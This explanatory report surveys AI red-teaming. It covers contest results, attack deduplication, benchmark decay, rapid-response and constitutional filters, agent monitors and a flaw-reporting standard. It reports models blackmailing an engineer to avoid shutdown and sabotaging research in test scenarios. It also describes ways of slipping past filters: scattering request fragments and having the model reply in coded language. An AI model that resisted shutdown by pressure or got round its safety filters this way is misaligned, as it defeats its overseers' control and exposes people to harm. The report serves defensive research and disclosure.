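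The conditions favoured attackers in some ways. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off any separate filters. But attackers could not adapt to the agent's response over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper limit on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in real life.

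The researchers built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, with up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran it on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 44 attacks, each percentage has a margin of error of 12 to 15 points, far smaller than the difference between the two groups. A tester who can run only a few dozen tests should start with attacks that have beaten the most robust models.

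Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. This is partly because the attacks were selected for having succeeded once, and some had succeeded by luck. Repeating each attack several times before adding it to the benchmark would have removed many of these, but the researchers considered that impractical for a contest of this size.

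### How software merges findings

The simplest way to remove duplicates is to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from each text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so a program can find exact copies almost instantly. Dziemian and colleagues removed copies this way before counting attacks. But changing a single comma changes the hash, so this method misses copies that have been even slightly reworded.

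To find near-duplicates, researchers usually follow these steps:

1. An embedding model turns each transcript or attack into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The embedding model that both Gray Swan studies used to find reusable attacks produces 768 numbers for each text.
2. A program compares two vectors *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). It multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.
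3. The program links every pair whose similarity is above a chosen threshold.
4. It treats all findings connected by links as one group.

Suppose the online shop from the first section has three findings. The vectors here are invented and have two numbers each to keep the arithmetic short.

| Finding | What the tester asked for | Vector | Why the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle story | A story in which a kind shop assistant refunds a kettle | (4, 3) | The chatbot carries out actions that fiction describes |
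| Toaster story | A rhyming story in which a kind shop assistant refunds a toaster | (3, 4) | A coding error allows toaster refunds at any time |
| Discount poem | A rhyming poem about a shop that gives everyone a discount code | (0, 5) | The chatbot carries out actions that fiction describes |

Each vector has a length of 5. The similarity between the kettle and toaster stories is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. It is 0.80 between the toaster story and the discount poem, and 0.60 between the kettle story and the poem.

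At a threshold of 0.9, the program merges the two stories and leaves the poem separate. An engineer would group the kettle story with the poem, because the same fix could stop both, and send the toaster story to whoever maintains the payment code. No threshold produces the engineer's grouping, because the kettle story and the poem are the least similar pair. At 0.75, the program links the toaster story to both of the others, so all three form one group.

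A tester could tell the difference by asking for a toaster refund without a story. If the chatbot still gives the refund, the story was irrelevant. The original transcripts do not contain this information, so a better embedding model would not solve the problem.

Zou and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 to look for attacks that people had reused with small changes, while Dziemian and colleagues used 0.8. The later team found five groups that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. All 63 attacks presented the conversation as a simulation that the attacker controlled.

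One participant had written all 63 attacks, and three other people had each written one of the next three groups. The groups therefore partly reflect individual writing habits. The 63 attacks are one person's idea tried in many places, so counting them as independent findings would overstate the evidence for a weakness. The number of models the idea worked on is better evidence that the weakness is widespread.

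### From 105,438 tactics to 5,688

Researchers had tried grouping attacks on a large scale before these contests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) drew on two public collections of conversations between chatbots and ordinary users who had not been asked to attack them. The researchers selected 16,854 messages that looked like jailbreaks. They read about 200 and named 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 look for these and any new tactics in the rest.

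GPT-4 identified 105,438 tactics, or about six per message, many of them repeats. Merging similar ones at a threshold of 0.75 left 5,688 groups. The researchers compared the tactics' definitions instead of their names, because tactics with very different names could have the same definition. This reduces the effect of wording, but a definition still describes what the attacker wrote, not why the model complied.

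Grouping the two collections separately gave 2,526 and 3,903 tactics, a total of 6,429. Grouping them together removed only 741 of these. The counts do not show whether the users of the two services had invented largely different tactics or the method had failed to match many equivalent ones.

The number of tactics also depends heavily on the method. Dziemian and colleagues started with more than 150,000 strategy descriptions, grouped them into nearly 1,000 clusters, and used a language model and their own judgement to reduce these to 27. Neither 27 nor 5,688 is the true number of ways to attack a model. A list of 27 is short enough for people to use, but its labels are weak predictors of whether an attack will work. The most successful strategy, which imitates the model's reasoning, succeeded in 4.3% of attempts that used it, compared with about 3.2% of all attempts.

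Merging duplicates can also change which attack method looks best. Jiang and colleagues combined the tactics they had found into new attacks and compared them with attacks from earlier programs. On the small model Vicuna-7B, their method found a working attack for 93% of harmful requests, compared with 89% for an older program called AutoDAN. They then measured how often each method could find one, two, three, four or five different attacks within 30 tries, counting attacks as different only if their similarity was below 0.75. Averaged over those five targets, their method succeeded 88% of the time and AutoDAN 19%. AutoDAN could usually find one attack but almost never a second, so a developer who relied on it might fix that attack and miss the rest.

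### Failure categories from an agent's own logs

Sorting by the place where an engineer would make a repair comes closer to sorting by cause. Cemri and colleagues do this in the program described in the first section, which builds a list of failure modes from an agent's logs. The program divides failures into three kinds:

- system failures, which engineers fix in the software around the agents
- role failures, which involve one agent's job, such as checking another agent's answers
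- domain failures, in which the agent lacks knowledge of the subject

The program first analyzes a sample of logs to identify what the system does and which roles its agents have. It then drafts a list, which four language models try out. If their results differ too often, the program merges overlapping entries, adds missing ones or relabels unclear ones, and repeats the test with five new logs, for up to five rounds. In 203 recorded runs, the list typically shrank from 24 entries in the first draft to 20 before these rounds began.

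The resulting lists match human judgement fairly well. Four experts had labelled 117 logs using a manually written list of 20 categories. When language models labelled the same logs, they agreed more closely with the experts on the broad area of failure when using the program's list (a kappa of 0.68) than when using the experts' own list (0.52).

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether the lists help agents improve. In the mathematics test below, software repeatedly redesigned an agent using descriptions of its failures. In the coding tests, agents checked their own work against the list.

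| Test | No feedback | Free-text criticism | Fixed list of 14 failure modes | List from the system's own logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 655 mathematics problems | 84.6% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| 50 coding tasks with SWE-agent | 50% | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| 50 coding tasks with Claude Code, average of three runs | 64.0% | Not tested | 67.3% | 70.7% |

Named failure modes helped more than free-text criticism in both tests that compared them. The extra benefit of a tailored list is less certain, because with SWE-agent it amounts to one task out of 50, and the mathematics result comes from a single run. These tests involved ordinary mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence that such lists would help with red-team findings.

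Using a list too mechanically can do harm. In another experiment, a language model had to predict whether an agent's run had succeeded. Access to the list generally helped, but forcing the model to check every entry made its predictions worse, because it began to predict failure for successful runs too. A human reviewer with a long checklist might make the same mistake.

The lists may not carry over to other systems, since lists for different domains shared few entries. The average overlap rose from 14% to 50% when the researchers reduced the entries to broad families, such as repeating the same step or using the wrong format. One shop could therefore warn another that its agent tends to get stuck in loops, but a detailed entry about a refund checker would be of no use to a shop without one.

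A list can also become outdated for the system that produced it. In the mathematics test, 12 of the 28 failure modes listed midway through no longer occurred by the 92nd redesign. The program can update a list as the system changes, but anyone comparing failure counts over time would need to relabel the old logs.

### Why old attacks stop being good tests

A benchmark built from findings starts to lose value as soon as developers can train against it. Dziemian and colleagues ran their 2,679 attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, and 16% succeeded, compared with 45% against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison is slightly unfair to the older model because the benchmark includes attacks selected because they had succeeded against it. But there are at most 369 of those, and even if all of them worked again, about 36% of the remaining attacks also succeeded. The newer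 model was clearly better at resisting these attacks, but the scores cannot show whether it would resist new ones equally well.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes models as increasingly robust to known, fixed attacks, and argues that tests must keep changing because real attackers change their methods. Dziemian and colleagues point out that some defences had blocked every attack in a fixed test, but attackers who adapted their methods got past them easily. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 22 studies that attacked agents and found few tests of defences against attackers who adapt.

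Willison (2026) thinks developers have made prompt injection much harder through model training, but warns that even 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee safety. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%, but only for attackers of similar skill using similar methods.

Published attacks can also enter a model's training data by accident, since developers collect much of that data from the internet. A model might then learn to refuse the published wording without becoming any safer. Testers can check for this by writing new versions of each attack. If the model resists the published attacks but the new versions often succeed, its benchmark score makes it look safer than it is.

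Models are also getting better at recognising tests. An agent that notices simulated tools or an implausible email may behave more carefully than it would in real use, which would make its score misleading even if nobody had trained it on the benchmark. More realistic scenarios should help. Dziemian and colleagues built their coding scenarios partly from real agents' transcripts and planned to use more real transcripts and tools in later contests.

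One remedy is a held-out test set, which the organisers keep secret. Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software but withheld most of the attacks, releasing 95 that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, while the British and American government institutes received all the attacks.

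Sharing attacks with developers helps them fix their models but weakens the test, because a company can train on the attacks that beat its model. Attacks on rival companies' closed models are a better test because the company has not received them, and many will also work on its model. Even these attacks can lose their secrecy, since testing a model on a company's own servers means sending the attacks to that company.

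The other remedy is to refresh the test set with new attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan repeated its indirect-attack contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents. This contest tests the surrounding software as well as the model.

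| Problem | Held-out test set | Refreshed test set |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train on the attacks | Helps unless the developers receive them | Helps until the organisers share the new attacks |
| Attacks leak into training data | Helps while the attacks stay secret | Helps because new attacks have not had time to leak |
| Models recognise the test | Helps little | Helps if the scenarios also become more realistic |
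| Attackers invent new methods | Does not help | Helps if participants find those methods |
| People want to compare results over time | Works well | Works poorly unless some tests stay the same |

Refreshed tests are hard to compare, as the two Gray Swan contests show. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first and 3.2% in the second, but these rates don't show how much agents improved, because the second contest had different models and scenarios, excluded direct attacks and usually required concealment.

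Organisers could combine the two remedies by keeping a set of old attacks secret for comparison and adding new ones in each round. Developers can still use the published attacks as regression tests. If a new model falls for an attack that has been public for two years, its developer has a flaw to fix, but resisting that attack is only weak evidence that the model is secure.

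## Training defences on a few known jailbreaks

An attack that has become a weak test can still help to train a defence. But a finding shows only one wording of an attack, and attackers can easily change the wording. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write many variants of a known jailbreak and then trained a filter on them. After seeing one example of each type of attack, their best filter cut the success rate of further attacks of those types by 99.6%.

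Anthropic has since put trained filters into its products and revised them in response to reported jailbreaks. The filters also block some harmless requests, and a filter trained to stop one kind of attack may detect it by features that have little to do with why it is dangerous.

### One example, a thousand variants

Peng and colleagues started from the observation that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of their release. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking each type, instead of trying to stop every attack in advance. Their procedure has four steps:

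1. The developer notices a successful jailbreak, possibly after the harmful reply has gone out.
2. A language model summarises the attack's strategy, then writes a new attack in the same style with a different harmful request. It makes 1,000 attempts for each type of attack.
3. The developer adapts the defence using the original attack, the variants and a set of harmless messages.
4. If the defence is a retrained filter, the developer adjusts its threshold to keep the overall refusal rate where it was.

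To test this, the researchers built a benchmark from six published types of attack. One hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking task, another escalates gradually over several turns, and another encodes the request. The researchers kept a variant of each type out of the defences' training, such as a different encoding. The training attacks and the two sets of test attacks all used different harmful requests.

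The researchers protected three models, including GPT-4o, with Llama Guard 2, a small model from Meta that checks each message before the main model answers. They compared five ways of using the examples.

| Method | How it uses the examples | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the filter | Best on both seen attack types and unseen variants |
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks | Strong on seen types, much weaker on unseen variants |
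| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on vectors that represent the messages | Also much weaker on unseen variants |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the filter the five most similar examples | Lost less on unseen variants than regex or embedding |
| Defence prompt | Adds a model-written passage to the user's message | Sometimes better on unseen variants than on seen types |

With one example of each jailbreak type, fine-tuning the guard cut attack success more than 240-fold on the seen types and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. Much of this reduction came from the generated examples. An average of 12% of attacks succeeded across the two tests when the researchers only repeated the original example during training, compared with about 1.3% when they made 1,000 attempts at generating variants. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the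 strongest reduced attack success by about 40%, and the improvement across the models in between was uneven.

All five methods increased refusals of harmless messages, with fine-tuning causing the smallest increase. Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable, but the test was fairly easy. The harmless messages came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from which software had already removed inappropriate content. That probably removed many of the harmless messages that most resemble attacks, such as a crime novelist's questions about poison. The retrained filter's training data also included other WildChat messages, which the researchers acknowledge probably helped it.

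The unseen variants, which the researchers chose, also closely resembled known attacks. A real attacker who notices that a filter has changed may try something unrelated, or design an attack around the retraining method.

The method also depends on the language model's summary of the attack. In the shop example from the previous section, the toaster story worked because of a coding error that allowed toaster refunds at any time. A model given only the transcript would probably attribute the refund to the story and write a thousand more stories. The filter would learn to block fiction, but anyone who asked plainly for a toaster refund would still get one.

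Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can spot successful jailbreaks soon enough to act on them. Rapid response therefore suits misuse that takes many conversations, because the developer can step in before much harm is done, but it is a poor defence against a request whose first answer could cause a disaster.

### Filters that learn from rules and from bounties

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules for what the model may and may not help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain tightly controlled chemicals. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples, even if it has only a few real attacks to learn from.

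One filter checked the user's message and another checked the reply as the model wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these first-generation filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic also offers rewards to outsiders who defeat its filters. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in filters it had not yet deployed publicly, so that it could find weaknesses before customers depended on the filters.

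*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two failure modes that further testing found in the 2025 filters. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through innocent-looking material and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer in coded language, which could look harmless to a filter that saw only the answer.

These disguises also made the model less capable. One such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. Cunningham and colleagues still considered the attacks worrying, because the difference between the two results suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced the model's capability less.

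The researchers changed the filter's input so that the new filter checks the reply together with the conversation that led to it, which makes coded language easier to detect. More training examples might have helped the old filters detect particular disguises, but knowing why the attacks worked was more useful here than having a large number of them.

In tests by red-teamers, the old filters had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts and the new filter had 2 in 226,000, so the new filter failed at about half the rate. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because if both systems were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the new filter's favour about a quarter of the time. The old and new filters also protected different models, although the researchers doubt that this made much difference.

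Like the new filter, the final version checks the whole exchange, but it uses much less compute. A simple program first checks the model's internal activity, which the model produces anyway, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more thorough check. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that obtained fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts had broken an earlier version of the two-stage system with substantial effort and automated tools.

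When Anthropic ran the final version in the background on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first generation. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the false-alarm rate could be lower than 0.05%.

### Who pays for a quick fix

Anthropic's largest public test of rapid response came in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which led the US to impose export controls. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The classifier nearly always stops the technique, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how much more often.

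The security benefit may have been small. Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. By the company's own account, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, but defending against it now causes more false alarms for programmers. Anthropic had another reason to act, since it had suspended the model for all users after the government's order.

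A shared measure of severity could help developers decide which findings justify this cost. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposes scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
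- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first of these. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the filter's boundary would still reach only low-risk material. At launch, the filters blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked some test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

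In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training examples and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The company checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for dangerous requests, but does not report how many the filter misses, so readers cannot tell how much of the reduction came from distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately and how much from being more lenient overall.

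Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

### Teaching the answer or the reason

A filter can protect users even if the model behind it has learned nothing. But when the failure lies in the model's own choices, developers usually want the model to avoid it even in situations they have not thought of. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on examples of a failure achieves this.

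They studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. When a fictional scenario gave a model a strong goal and a chance to pursue it unethically, the model sometimes did so, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

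The researchers first trained on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to explain its ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but training on the second, which had better reasoning, reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. A larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1%.

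Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text by using a very different dataset, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the tests had not reduced misbehaviour in separate audits.

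| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with better reasoning | About 3%, or 1% with more data |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewrite | About 1% |

In the final rewrite in the table, Claude revised each answer to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on the advice without this rewrite was little better than no extra training. Most of the improvement therefore came from the quality of the answers rather than from changing the subject from the assistant's dilemmas to the user's.

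Documents about the constitution also helped, especially when combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. In one experiment, the combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

The released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

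These experiments involved only Anthropic's models, and the researchers do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They think training on known failures makes sense for a narrow problem, such as a particular jailbreak, which is the problem Peng and colleagues set out to solve. But a developer can't tell from a transcript whether a problem is narrow. After running experiments, the researchers judged that blackmail was a symptom of a broader problem, which probably arose because Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and rarely involved tools. A developer who trains on each new finding right away may never run such experiments.

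### Harmless twins

A filter also has to learn which messages to allow, and a collection of successful attacks contains no examples of those. Suppose the online shop trains a filter on a thousand versions of the kettle story. Every version contains a story and ends in a forbidden refund, so the filter can score perfectly by blocking every message that contains a story. Adding ordinary customer messages to the training data would barely help, because so few of them contain stories that the filter could still block every story and score well.

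The shop could instead pair each attack with a harmless request, in which a customer tells the same story but bought the kettle 12 days ago and is entitled to a refund. A filter that looks only at the story would treat both requests the same way and get exactly one of each pair right. To do better, it would have to check the purchase date.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used twins to train a monitor for AI agents. Before each action, the monitor decides whether to let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. Most existing training data labelled an agent's whole run as safe or unsafe. Gu and colleagues had a language model label individual steps, marking where the risk first became visible, which step broke the rules and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. They also labelled what went wrong, how the agent erred, what harm resulted and where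 the pressure to misbehave came from.

Some failures rarely appear in ordinary logs, such as those in which another agent or a stored memory misleads an agent, so the researchers used red teaming to produce more examples. In each round, a program listed the categories that had too few examples or in which the monitor made mistakes. Language models playing specialists in areas such as security and operations then wrote new tasks in those categories. Each unsafe run was paired with another that had the same goal and earlier steps but differed in one detail, such as a permission or the recipient of a message. Another model checked the results.

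Gu and colleagues compared the monitor trained with and without these extra runs. Adding the runs improved every overall measure they used, and the monitor missed fewer violations and interrupted harmless work less often. Because the red-teamed data included both unsafe runs and twins, the comparison does not show how much the twins contributed on their own.

Across five benchmarks, the finished monitors did better overall than other openly available ones but worse than the strongest commercial models. The last column of the table is Youden's *J*, the percentage of unsafe runs a monitor flags plus the percentage of safe runs it leaves alone, minus 100. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

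| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left alone | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% | 30.8 |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% | 34.8 |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% | 46.2 |
| StepSafe (4 billion parameters) | 27.6% | 80.0% | 53.0 |
| StepSafe (8 billion parameters) | 21.7% | 74.8% | 54.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% | 66.6 |

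ShieldAgent catches the most attacks of the monitors compared, but it also interrupts almost two-thirds of safe runs. An agent interrupted that often would be nearly useless, and its owner might well switch the monitor off.

The researchers also tested whether the monitor could tell a safe run from an unsafe run of the same task, using 327 such pairs. Before this training, the model judged both runs correctly in 36% of pairs and flagged both as unsafe in 55%. StepSafe judged both correctly in 75.5%. The pairs came from only 36 tasks, so this is weaker evidence than 327 separate tasks would provide.

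### Rules made from false alarms

Part of that improvement came from treating false alarms as findings. During training, StepSafe logs the safe steps at which it wrongly intervened. Once it has at least three similar cases from at least two runs, the monitor writes a rule explaining when an apparent violation of that kind is harmless.

A program tests the rule on up to three of the false alarms and up to five similar violations, including the unsafe counterparts of harmless runs. It accepts the rule only if the rule exempts at least half of the false alarms and none of the violations. If the rule exempts a violation, the monitor can rewrite it once. Accepted rules then guide the rest of the training.

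Feedback about violations alone had reduced the share of safe runs the monitor left alone from 79.1% to 77.1%. Adding the rules raised that share to 80.0%, and the monitor intervened less often long before any harm was due. But the share of violations it missed rose slightly, from 20.4% to 21.3%.

Five violations are a small test of a rule. A rule that wrongly excused a fifth of all violations would pass five random checks about a third of the time. StepSafe makes the test harder by including the most similar violation it has, but a developer who planned to rely on such a rule for years should test it on many more violations.

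### When nobody can read the lesson

The most readable defence in *Rapid Response*, a list of text patterns, was among the worst at handling new variants. An engineer can see what each pattern blocks and delete any that cause trouble. The retrained filter handled new variants far better, but it is harder to inspect and edit because what it learned is spread across billions of numbers.

This makes the filter hard to maintain. Suppose the shop starts selling children's books, and its chatbot now has to discuss stories. The filter keeps blocking customers, but nobody can find and remove the part that came from the kettle finding. The engineers have to retrain the filter, and if they threw away the original transcript and the variants, they may not know which attack it was meant to stop. They face the same problem when they replace the filter with a newer model.

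Anthropic was in a better position when it loosened its biology filter, because the filter's rules were written in ordinary language. Staff could discuss them, show them to experts and rewrite them. But the rules only describe what the filter should do, so the company still had to retrain the filter and test whether it followed them.

Anthropic at first hid the Fable 5 safeguards that covered the development of advanced language models. Willison quotes its explanation that hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause few false alarms, because attackers could not easily probe them. Anthropic then decided this was "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to show users each time a request went to a weaker model, and to give software developers the reason for each refusal. Without such notices, people cannot report false alarms they do not know about, and a tester may mistake the filter's refusal for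 the model's own.

Training these defences already produces much of this knowledge in readable form. The model that writes variants in *Rapid Response* first summarises the attack's strategy, and that summary is close to a description of a failure mode. StepSafe's rules describe when something that looks like a violation is harmless. If developers stored these texts with the original finding, its harmless counterpart and the filter's version number, an engineer could later check whether the summary was right or use it to train a different filter.

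## FLARE-AI: sending one report to everyone affected

A filter trained on a reported jailbreak protects only the company that received the report. Other companies may need the report just as much, because many flaws are transferable, meaning they affect several developers' systems. Many of the attacks in Gray Swan's contests transferred in this way.

Suppose the kettle story works on three companies' models, but the tester has tried it on only one shop's chatbot. The developer of the model behind that chatbot gets a report, and the other two developers don't. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, threat analyst Lauren McIlvenny points out that people who spot a problem in one system aren't checking whether every other vendor has the same weakness.

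A tester who knows that a flaw transfers to other systems could spend a day or more filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Many jailbreaks are posted on social media instead, where attackers can also read them.

### Three proposals from 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard report for AI flaws, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection for testers, and a better way to distribute reports. Its 34 authors included specialists in security, machine learning and law.

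Two of them, Longpre and Appel, describe the proposals in more detail in a summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The standard report would identify the system, the time, the flaw, the policies it violates and the steps to reproduce it. For bad outputs, it would also state how often they appear in response to relevant prompts, much as the DEF CON panel required.

The legal protection, called a safe harbour, is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its rules for testing. Researchers want this because many companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and either ban could be read broadly enough to cover red teaming. One company's promise does not bind another, so someone who tests the kettle story on models from three companies needs three safe harbours. As a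 result, the people best placed to show that a flaw is transferable also take the most legal risk.

The last proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to everyone who could act on it, including developers, data suppliers, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set a period of secrecy before telling the public, and help settle companies' requests for more time.

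### Twelve forms compared

Many of the same researchers developed FLARE-AI, which supplies the standard report and software for distributing it. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. They looked at most of these systems' forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

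| Feature | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| Total fields | From 7 (OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS) |
| Required fields | From 4 (the same OpenAI form) to between 18 and 20 (the US agency CISA) |
| Anonymous reports | 3 of 12 systems accept them |
| A route to public disclosure | 9 of 12 |
| Sharing or coordination with other organisations | 8 of 12 |
| A question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or soon will | 2 of 12 (CERT/CC and Google) |

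Forms with more fields do not always collect more types of information. The researchers counted the types of information each form covers, such as a flaw's severity or the steps to reproduce it. MITRE's 53 fields cover 19 types, while the OECD's 29 fields cover 21. OpenAI's seven fields cover 11, the same number as AVID's form, which has at least 13 fields.

Most reporting forms have no separate fields for the model's version or for how the tester accessed the model. The access route matters because a chatbot on a website may have safeguards that the API lacks. Developers also want the reporter's location, because different laws may apply.

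The forms also use incompatible categories. Anthropic's form classifies reports by flaw and by the attacker's tactics, OpenAI's form for harmful content classifies them by harm, and CISA's classifies them by the effect on the system. If the kettle refund is labeled only "financial loss", for example, no program can convert that into another kind of label.

Testers also have trouble working out what each organisation accepts. Google defines four categories of prompt attack, but its bounty programme covers only three and sends content violations elsewhere. OpenAI has more than one form that could apply to the same problem.

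### Reporting the kettle refund

Longpre and colleagues showed early versions of FLARE-AI to 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted detail. The finished form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those that apply to the case.

It opens with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If so, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two are whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. Together, these give four types of report:

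| | A malicious person could use the flaw | No malicious use is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The kettle refund is a vulnerability if the tester used a practice copy of the shop, but a security incident if the shop paid out real money. The chatbot that gives worse answers to customers with foreign names would be a real-world incident, and whoever reported it would not have to answer questions about attackers. Answering these questions is easier than choosing between "vulnerability", "hazard" and "incident".

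The tester then has to complete six fields:

| Required field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | An identifier for the tester, who does not have to give contact details |
| System | The shop's chatbot and the model behind it, or "unknown" |
| Type of flaw | Vulnerability |
| Description | The chatbot issued a forbidden refund while writing a story about one |
| Impact | Economic |
| Time | When the tester saw the refund |

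The shop would learn from these entries that it had a problem, but it would need more information to reproduce it. The steps to reproduce the flaw, the evidence and the statistics are all optional. A careful tester would add the full conversation and the success rates with and without the story. The tester could also give a session number so that the developer could find the conversation in its own logs.

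In response to the consultation, the designers let reporters rate severity separately for individuals and for society, because a problem such as sycophancy may look minor in one conversation but be serious across millions. They also renamed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original label could make testers seem to admit that they had broken the rules themselves.

### A file that computers can read

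When the form is complete, FLARE-AI produces a JSON file, in which every entry has a label that software can recognise. A second version, JSON-LD, adds links to shared definitions so that a program can tell when two reports concern the same product. The file can be converted for CVE, AVID or CERT/CC, so recipients don't have to retype the details.

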